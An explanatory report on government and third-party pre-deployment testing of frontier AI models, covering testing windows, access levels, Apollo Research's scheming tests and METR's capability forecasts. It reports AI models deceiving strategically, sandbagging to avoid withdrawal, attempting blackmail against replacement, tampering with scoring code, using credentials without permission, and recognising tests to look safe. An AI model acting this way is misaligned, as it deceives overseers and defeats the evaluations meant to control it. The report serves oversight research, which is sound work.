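# How much government and third-party pre-deployment testing reveals about internally used AI models

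## When outside testers see a model, from training to release

Companies that build advanced AI models usually use a new model internally before offering it to anyone else. Engineers write code with it, researchers run experiments with it, and automated systems use it without a person watching each step. When a developer's own staff or systems use a model for real work, this is called internal deployment. It often lasts weeks or months, and some models are never offered outside the company.

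Four outside organisations do much of the testing of such models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the testing body in the US Department of Commerce. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that assesses what models can do and the risks they pose. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

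Most of the work outside testers do is called "pre-deployment testing", where "deployment" nearly always means release to the public. A model may have been in daily use inside the company for two months when its pre-deployment test begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines deployment more broadly, counting a system as deployed once anyone, inside or outside the company, can put it to direct, economically relevant use. Under that definition, the same test would come two months after deployment.

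### From training run to release

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and each can behave a little differently from the one before. Staff can start using any checkpoint that works well enough. Later the developer chooses a release candidate, which is the version it intends to release or one close to it. At release, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

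OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month, eventually more than 50 of them, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It released the model on March 14, 2023, so some outsiders may have had versions of it for as long as seven months. That is unusual, because outside testers often get days rather than weeks, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

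Testers with early access see a model that is still changing. One of the GPT-4 testers was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC had access to several early versions but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on ARC's own examples). OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to ARC's tests, including a longer context (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and better problem-solving. ARC would have to repeat its tests on the final version, with fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

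The same team later tested an early version alongside the released one (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). They gave both versions the same software for taking actions on a computer and set them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack. Agents built on either version could complete only the easiest tasks.

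Early tests are less informative about the released product because the model changes between versions, but they may be more useful for understanding internal deployment, since staff could be using the same early checkpoint that testers received. Which version the testers had, and whether staff were using it, matters as much as the date of the test.

Late access, by contrast, leaves a very short testing window, the period in which an outside tester can use a given version. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judge that with three weeks or less, testers can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

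UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with substantial manual work take another week or two, and the deepest ones, in which full teams of experts try to draw out harmful behaviour, can take several weeks. The institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one to be released. It acknowledges that how similar a proxy has to be is an open scientific question.

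### Four dates and three intervals

Four dates are enough to describe most cases:

- **I**, first internal use: the day the developer's staff or systems begin real work with the model.
- **T**, start of outside testing: the day an outside tester first gets access.
- **R**, release: the day the developer offers the model to outside users.
- **P**, first public report: the day the public can first read an account of the model's abilities or risks, from the developer or from a tester.

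Subtracting these dates gives three intervals. T − I is how long the model was in use before testing. R − T is how much time testers have before release. P − I, the public's delay, is how long the company used the model before the public could read anything about it.

Take an invented example. Staff begin using a model on March 10 (I). An outside tester gets access on April 19 (T). The company releases the model on May 3 (R) and publishes the system card, with a summary of the test, on the same day (P). Then:

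- T − I = 40 days in use before testing
- R − T = 14 days' notice before release
- P − I = 54 days' delay for the public

The company could truthfully write that an independent body had tested the model before deployment, even though the model had done 40 days of work before any outsider looked at it. The first two intervals add up to R − I, the time between first internal use and release, so if those dates are fixed, each extra day the testers get before release means one less day of untested use.

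Companies seldom publish I. Sometimes the public record shows only that staff were already using the model on some day d. I is then no later than d, and the model was in use for at least T − d before testing. If staff and testers had different checkpoints, T − I has to be calculated separately for each version, and a single figure for "the model" may mislead.

T can also be hidden. METR gives each nonpublic model an animal codename, limits knowledge of the model to the researchers directly involved, and warns its staff against even confirming that they lack access to something, because a denial also reveals information. Under these rules, the absence of a published test is very weak evidence that no test took place.

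A rule that outside testing must start before release (T < R) sets no deadline if the company never releases the model. The developer can use the model for a year, untested, and still comply. There is likewise no deadline for publication (P) if the only promised publication is a system card at release. A rule tied to first use (T ≤ I) avoids this gap, as does a review held at fixed intervals, such as the company-level assessments of internally used AI that METR began in 2026.

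### The case for testing before internal use

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argues that testing should be triggered earlier than a model's public release. METR says pre-release testing makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because the main danger from those products falls on the people who buy them. But an AI model can put the public at risk in three ways while it is still inside the company.

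Someone may steal an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without safeguards. Testing before release does little about that risk. An employee may also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, while only a few people know that it exists. Or the model may pursue aims that nobody intended, and sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR adds that this last danger could arise even during training. It compares AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which societies require to be secured long before anyone uses them.

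These dangers start on different dates, and earlier testing helps with some more than others. Misuse by staff begins at I, so a test before I could at least alert the company to the risks of giving staff the model. Theft is possible as soon as there are weights worth stealing, whether or not anyone uses the model, and no test prevents it. METR points out that a company can end the risk from use by customers or staff by withdrawing their access, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist. The proposal therefore calls for other measures besides early tests, including forecasts of a model's capabilities before training, better security for weights, monitoring of internal use, published policies on all this, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

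METR asks that models be tested for dangerous capabilities at least before *widespread* internal use. This allows a small group of staff to try a model first, which they need to do even just to find out whether it works. But "widespread" is undefined, so a company could interpret it very loosely.

METR regards tests before release as necessary but insufficient. It also grants that secrecy provides some security, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of. Its argument was written about systems that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. For a weak model, there would be little reason to require outside testing before anyone in the company may use it.

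### What different kinds of access can show

An early test reveals little if the tester has very limited access to the model. The least a developer can offer is ordinary access through an API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to a model and receive its answers. With the normal safeguards on, this access shows roughly what a customer could get out of the model. It is a poor guide to what the model is able to do, because a refusal can look like an inability from outside. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on the number of requests can also leave the tester with too few results for sound statistics.

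Testers therefore ask for a version with reduced safeguards. This may be a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or the normal model with its input and output filters switched off. UK AISI wants both the helpful-only version and the one intended for release, as well as the ability to fine-tune. Testing is clumsier without such a version. When GPT-4 or Claude refused a step, Kinniment and colleagues edited its text by hand, replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, and let it continue. One phishing run needed ten of these edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

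A helpful-only version gives testers a better idea of what someone who stole the model, or an employee with special permissions, could do with it. Testers also want the normal version because the helpful-only one cannot show whether the normal version's safeguards hold. Testing a helpful-only version still cannot prove that the model lacks an ability, since nobody can try every input and a better method might have drawn out more.

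Raw chain of thought is the unedited reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, which developers often hide from ordinary users. It helps testers distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit in the model's abilities. It can also reveal that a model has recognised that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected an awareness of being tested. However, the reasoning text is limited as evidence because it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

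Company documents and staff interviews can cover training data, the company's own test results, incident records, and which employees may use the model and with what permissions. For internal deployment, this is the most important kind of access, because questioning a model through an API cannot show how many staff use it, which systems it can reach or who monitors it. However, the company chooses what to hand over, and the tester often cannot check it.

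Such disclosure can be very limited. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which was useful but much less informative than seeing the results. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues propose levels of assurance for audits, and at the highest level the auditor directly verifies enough to rule out both honest error and deception by the company.

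Outside testers seldom get "white-box" access, which lets a tester examine and alter a model's internal workings. With it, they can find behaviour that they would miss by only asking the model questions and reading its answers.

### Why developers limit access

Leaks are the reason developers and researchers bring up most. A tester who studies the safety filters learns how to get past them, and those notes would help an attacker. Even modest technical access can expose trade secrets. For example, the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. People who test for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven groups, including theft of the model, stolen login credentials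 and access that persists after it should have ended.

Staff time is the other main constraint. Employees have to set up the access, secure it and answer questions, often while they are preparing a release. A long testing window may also delay the release.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements, document rooms on company premises and a single staff contact for testers. They consider leaks by testers unlikely. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support and drew on workshops that included AI developers, discuss the security risks at greater length, but they too want wider access under better controls. Both works mostly describe what could go wrong, and neither counts how often testers have leaked anything, so it is hard to say how much caution the risk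 justifies.

Another reason Charnock and colleagues list is that the company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. This reason has little to do with security, and everyone else would quite possibly benefit from the disclosure.

All of these reasons are probably stronger for a model that only staff use. The model's existence may itself be a trade secret, and there is no launch to make the effort worthwhile.

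### Outside testing in 2023 and 2024

ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help, and found that the versions it saw could not. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 before release, in the first half of 2023. These were more trial runs than inspections, and METR itself later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything".

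Governments became involved that November, when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, promising that the British institute would work "in lockstep" with an American institute of the same name. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and leading companies would work together to test new models before release.

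Several months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with UK AISI before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It is unclear exactly what the companies had promised. UK AISI gave a more positive account in 2024, reporting that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since the model it tested could have been Google DeepMind's.

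METR's public record has a gap over the same period. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entries between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024, though METR may have done unpublished work in between. It lists two more evaluations before the end of 2024. The American institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024 as well. According to METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the evaluations it did with developers in 2024 and early 2025 typically took place before public release.

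Even when a company released a model, outside testers did not always see it first. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* confirmed in summer 2025 that Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without giving UK AISI access beforehand. The company said it did share the model with the institute, which would mean that UK AISI got access only after release.

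## Apollo Research and the early versions of Claude Opus 4 and 4.6

Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic released either model. After the first test, Apollo advised Anthropic not to use that version at all. The second test ended without a formal assessment.

### The warning about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic contracted with Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Apollo received "an early snapshot" and tested its tendency and ability to commit sabotage. Anthropic did not date the snapshot or state how long Apollo had it. The model's training data ran to March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported its release on May 22, so Apollo probably tested the snapshot in the last twelve weeks or so before release.

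Apollo's tests put the model in invented situations, some set at fictional companies, where deception or sabotage might help it reach a goal. Most began with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) telling the model to pursue its goal "at any cost". None used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, honest assistant.

Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot subverted its instructions more proactively than earlier models, and it sometimes kept up a deception when questioned. It could also deliberately underperform when it found information that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. But its attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause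 a catastrophe by scheming.

Apollo nevertheless found that the snapshot schemed very often when deception was useful. It wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally", which meant that Anthropic's own staff shouldn't use the snapshot either. Apollo based this advice on how often the snapshot schemed, because it thought the snapshot was too weak to do very serious harm.

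The public could read this advice on release day because Anthropic put it in the system card. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing cards, so a similar warning about another company's model might have come out later or not at all.

### What Anthropic changed before release

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, and it described the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 as "highly concerning". It attributed Apollo's results "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. Such a model would do badly in tests with instructions to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as toy company names, made the absolute size of the risk hard to judge.

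While investigating the defect, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but it did not think the omission was the only cause, and it made several other changes to the training. In a related test, Anthropic told the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the released model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

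However, nobody reported results from Apollo's own tests on the released model. Anthropic believed, based mainly on an automated audit, that the model's behaviour in such scenarios was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". In the audit, another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour, following 207 written instructions. Some of the instructions set up situations much like Apollo's.

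The audit is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a rerun by Apollo would have been. Anthropic wrote the instructions, and its models played the user and scored the results. Anthropic had also trained Claude Opus 4 on a small number of prompts derived from the audit, which could make the audit too easy. It added new instructions as a precaution and expected the training to have only a small effect on the results.

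Some of the behavior Apollo saw probably remained in the released version. Anthropic found that extreme acts of self-preservation were rare and difficult to elicit in that version, but still more common than in earlier models. In one contrived scenario, where the model's only other option was to accept being replaced, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

At least one outside group, Eleos AI Research, interviewed an intermediate snapshot of Claude Opus 4 about the model's possible welfare and then checked its findings on the final version. Anthropic did not explain why Apollo had not also checked its findings on the final version.

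Five months after release, Anthropic (2025) finalised a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which METR reviewed. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The analysis focused on use inside Anthropic or a major government, where the model would probably have the most powerful tools. The report assessed the released version and its safeguards, so it does not show that Apollo was wrong about the snapshot.

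### Which early results hold for later versions

Early tests measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, and findings about ability are probably more likely to stay true of later versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares successive snapshots on about 200 dangerous-capability tasks. A later snapshot scored clearly worse than an earlier one on only eight of them. On three of those eight, scores fell because later snapshots refused more often, and a helpful-only version still scored highly.

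If testers find a dangerous ability in an early snapshot, the released model very likely has it too. Not finding one is less informative, because later training can add one. Anthropic accounts for differences between snapshots by using the highest score that any of them achieved.

Taking the highest score makes less sense for tendencies, because developers train models specifically to remove the bad ones. Apollo's finding about Claude Opus 4 may have been fully correct when it was made and out of date by May 22. The test was still useful, because learning about the problem early allowed Anthropic to make some of its changes. If Apollo had first seen the model a few days before release, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying the release and releasing a model with a known defect.

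The easiest remedy is to repeat the most important tests on the final version. UK AISI did something like this with Claude Opus 4.6. It tested an early snapshot for three working days and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 and no assessment

According to Anthropic, Apollo received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, and Monday, January 26, 2026. Neither company gave the date access ended. The system card was public by February 6, so Apollo had at most 13 days, including ten working days, before publication. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate.

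Apollo did only preliminary testing. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model very often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint summary that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

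This was probably the right decision. If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, many readers would have been reassured. It is unclear whether Apollo asked for more time, or whether Anthropic would have agreed to it.

### How recognising a test weakens the result

Tests for scheming give a model a fictional opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves well, that may be because it would also do so in real use, or because it recognised the test.

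An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations of some kind. It recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does. The chance that *n* independent test runs all look clean is then:

(1 − *m*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations (*m*) and is tested 100 times (*n*). If the model never recognises a test, the chance of 100 clean runs is about 0.6%, so a clean result is strong evidence against misbehaviour at that rate. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the chance rises to about 61%, so the tester would probably see a clean result despite the misbehaviour.

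Running a scenario more times helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise it as a test. Otherwise, the tester has to invent more realistic scenarios and check whether the model recognises those too, which is difficult to do in a week or two.

Bad behaviour in a test is usually better evidence than good behaviour, since a model that recognised the test and wanted to look safe would not have misbehaved. This is one reason Apollo could give firm advice about Claude Opus 4 but not about Claude Opus 4.6. Bad results are also open to doubt, because a model might treat an obviously fictional situation as a game. Claude Opus 4 rarely remarked openly on being tested. Anthropic found possible examples in only 5 of 414 audit conversations with the final version.

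Counting such remarks is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which appear in Anthropic's card, show the difference:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions in which the model mentioned being in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correct when asked which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
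| Single test interactions that the model identified as tests | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newest model mentioned tests least often and was best at identifying them when asked. Oddly, Apollo saw many remarks about tests, while UK AISI saw few. They may have had different checkpoints, and they certainly used different scenarios.

UK AISI did report a result, but warned that the model's recognition of tests complicated it. It found no case of the model sabotaging AI safety research in a simulated internal deployment. Its tests covered a narrower question than Apollo's usual work, and it compared the model with two predecessors on the same tasks, which probably made three days more useful. The institute also said its tests could have missed sabotage that was extremely rare, or that the model put off until it was confident of not being caught.

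Anthropic researchers tried to measure how much the model's behaviour had changed because it recognised that it was being tested. They recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They subtracted one recording from the other to get a pattern associated with tests, then suppressed that pattern during the automated audit.

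Suppressing one of the four tested patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful user requests and system prompts. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. In three separate tests of more drastic misbehaviour, including blackmail, the rate stayed near zero whichever pattern was suppressed.

This suggests that recognition was hiding a modest amount of bad behaviour. However, suppression did not fully remove recognition. Signs of unspoken recognition remained fairly common in the blackmail test, so the true effect could be larger. An outside tester would need white-box access and a good deal of time to run this kind of experiment.

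### Whether staff were using the versions Apollo tested

Anthropic says its staff used Claude Opus 4 for ordinary work before its launch. The company also asked employees to spend at least an hour exploring nearly final versions of Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and collected over 100 formal reports of problems. It did not say when either activity took place or whether anyone had done real work with the snapshot Apollo tested. The public therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice against deploying that snapshot internally, or whether staff were already using it when Apollo gave the advice.

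More is known about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots during late-stage training, and a growing number used them. Many did ordinary engineering with them in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An automated monitor examined about 10% of the model's actions there. The monitor and staff reports revealed occasional reckless behaviour, such as using login credentials without permission, but no sign of systematic deception.

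Under time pressure, Anthropic staff also relied on Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to test it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, but did not think this was a significant risk with Claude Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. That reasoning is slightly circular, because it rests partly on results from the same evaluation process.

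Some outside users had access before release too. In the week of January 26, when Apollo received its second checkpoint, Anthropic was already comparing Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in conversations with users.

Staff were therefore using some version of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and quite possibly before January 24. But Anthropic did not publish the date when internal use began, or say how the snapshots its staff used correspond to the two that Apollo received. Without that information, outsiders cannot calculate T − I, the time in use before testing, for either of Apollo's snapshots.

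## METR's tests shortly before release, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos 5.2

Apollo tested the two Claude models for a tendency to deceive, whereas METR mostly measures ability. Between April 2025 and November 2026, METR published results for at least eight OpenAI and Anthropic releases it had tested beforehand. It mainly wanted to know whether a model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could acquire the resources to run independently and keep people from shutting it down.

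METR often reports its results as a 50% time horizon. It gives a model software tasks of very different lengths, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against that time. The time horizon is the time at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although the model may need much less time.

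| Model and date of METR's results | Version tested | Length and kind of access | Main result | Control of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 16, 2025 | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days; some of OpenAI's own results | Time horizon about 1h 30m | OpenAI summarised METR's report in its system card |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | 3 weeks; some reasoning text; company assurances | About 2h 15m | OpenAI summarised METR's report in its system card |
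| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | An early checkpoint and the final one | 10 days from first access to draft; some reasoning text; company assurances | About 2h 42m | OpenAI had to approve METR's report |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | Mythos 5, checkpoint not specified | API; a little company information | No upper bound; roughly on trend | METR's summary mentions no company review |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26, 2026 | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | API; raw chain of thought; questionnaire answers | 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counts cheating | OpenAI had to approve METR's summary |
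| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of API access; visible reasoning; extensive company data | Consistent with Anthropic's view that progress was on trend | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 9, 2026 | An early snapshot | API; questionnaire and interview | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off |

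The eighth model is Claude Opus 5.5. METR lists its evaluation under September 22, 2026, as a partnership with Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for such work, although developers give it free access to their models.

### o3 and the reports of shortened testing

OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini as well as the final candidates for release. METR evaluated the earlier checkpoints over 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. METR found o3 more capable than any other public model and ahead of its projections from past progress.

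METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all attempts. On a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored attempts that succeeded by cheating as failures.

A model that can inflate its score might also be able to lower it deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledged that outputs alone would not necessarily reveal it. METR concluded that testing a fully trained model gives only limited assurance about safety, and that stronger assurance might require tests during development.

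Five days before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said staff and testing groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months of testing for GPT-4.

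METR's 15 days are more than "just days", and The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* puts the evaluation at three weeks. These accounts could all be accurate, because the newspaper's sources may have worked in other groups, and the length of a project includes time for analysis as well as testing. METR's testing time didn't decline steadily after o3, since it had three weeks for GPT-5. Still, all the periods in the table are shorter than the EU code's 20 business days.

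### Reasoning from GPT-5 to later models

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it asked for and, in some tests, the model's reasoning text. METR estimated the time horizon of gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. OpenAI reported that an automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning, however, found that it sometimes mentioned being in a test, and in one run it correctly identified the exact METR task.

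METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers ten times faster, to mislead them seriously about its abilities, or to survive on its own. But it noted that by the time it got access, the best time to act on any serious danger from internal use or theft of the weights would already have passed.

METR therefore judged that its conclusions would probably still hold after some further development, as long as the improvement was no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5. The claim would cover a somewhat stronger model that METR had not tested but that OpenAI's staff might already be using.

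This inference also assumes that abilities keep improving at roughly the usual pace and that the test did not badly underestimate GPT-5. For the second assumption, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. If any of these assurances were false, GPT-5 might be much stronger than it looked, and a later model could be dangerous after only a small improvement.

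The margin was also fairly small. From o3 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew by half, from 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. Another increase of half would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months over the longer run, and about every four months more recently. OpenAI would use up the margin in about four months at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one.

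The claim was also circular. METR had defined "incremental" development by the size of the resulting improvement, so a model that improved a great deal would fall outside the claim. Nobody could tell from the claim alone whether it covered the models OpenAI would have in three months. METR later acknowledged the circularity and said that such claims should instead refer to calendar time or computing power.

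### The six-month forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR made that change in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. The new claim covered the next six months of development at OpenAI, unless there was an exceptional breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power.

The test was rushed. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a second one on November 7. OpenAI confirmed on November 11 that the second was final, but warned a day later that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR produced all its main results after that warning. It sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14, so it had about two days to gather the draft's main evidence, although it could have added more before publication on November 19.

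METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes had a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR checked whether its method had greatly underestimated the model. Of 385 runs on the longer tasks, 14 involved clear cheating, and counting those as successes would raise the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks as well would raise it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR also tried OpenAI's own software for running the model as an agent, but the model seemed to do worse with it.

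The checks for sandbagging were weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, 30 by hand and the rest with an automated monitor whose alerts people then reviewed. It found no sign that the model had hidden its abilities, but described this evidence as weak. In an earlier exercise, the same monitor had missed about a fifth of artificial examples of sandbagging.

For its forecast, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get many plausible combinations of a starting time horizon and a growth rate. It projected each combination forward and, for every future date, took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use well before release. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable variations of the method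 would give a figure below 20 hours.

METR gave two reasons to think that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for the dangers it was studying. First, if reviewing and correcting code takes more than a tenth of the time a programmer would need to write it, a model that writes code instantly still can't make the programmer ten times faster. A tenfold speedup would require models reliable enough to need very little checking, but a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Second, AI agents tend to do worse in messy real work than on benchmarks. METR mentioned agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

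The argument about speeding up research is reasonable, but it covers only some of what a model could do inside a company. METR left out the general risk of sabotage, which it had assessed for GPT-5, because a convincing assessment would probably require working much more closely with the developer. It also did not assess Codex-Max's alignment.

According to the report, OpenAI told METR that it was not relying on Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical tasks without some human oversight. METR did not verify these statements, which describe limits on internal use but not when it began or how many people were using the model.

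The 60-day head start was METR's own guess. OpenAI later gave it confidential information on the forecast's assumptions, and METR wrote that this supported the 20-hour limit. METR may therefore have a good idea of how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, but readers have to trust METR's judgment that 60 days was enough.

### How long the forecast holds if progress speeds up

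A simple calculation shows how much the six-month claim depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the tested model has a time horizon of *H* hours, time horizons double every *D* months, and internal models are *s* months ahead of the released one. Internal models then reach a limit of *B* hours after about

*t* = *D* × log₂(*B*/*H*) − *s* months.

For Codex-Max, *H* is 2.7 hours, *B* is 20 hours and *s* is two months. Going from 2.7 to 20 hours takes about 2.9 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is 11.6 months, or 9.6 after subtracting the two-month head start. The table gives the result for other doubling times, and for a model whose true time horizon was at the top of METR's confidence interval.

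| Time horizons double every | Months until internal models reach 20 hours, starting from 2h 42m | Starting from 5h 50m |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18.2 | 10.4 |
| 4 months | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 months | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 months | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 0.9 | Already past it |

With METR's central estimate, the claim holds for six months if doubling takes at least 2.8 months. With the high estimate, doubling must take at least 4.5 months, so at the four-month pace METR had already observed, the claim would hold for slightly less than six months. Faster progress also makes the internal models' head start matter more. Internal models two months ahead of the released model have time horizons about 20% longer if time horizons double every seven months, and twice as long if they double every two months.

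Progress probably sped up in early 2026, at least at Anthropic. The company tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the score rose by about eight points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic calculated that growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the speedup began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

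If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factors, starting from a four-month doubling time, the Codex-Max claim would hold for about 4.2 months under the lower factor and three weeks under the higher one. This assumption is very uncertain because index points do not convert neatly into time horizons. The higher factor also depends heavily on one model.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Anthropic had probably passed the worst case in METR's forecast for OpenAI a month early, though perhaps not the 20-hour limit. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't refute it, but the result does show that a forecast for one company may be a poor guide to what another uses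 internally.

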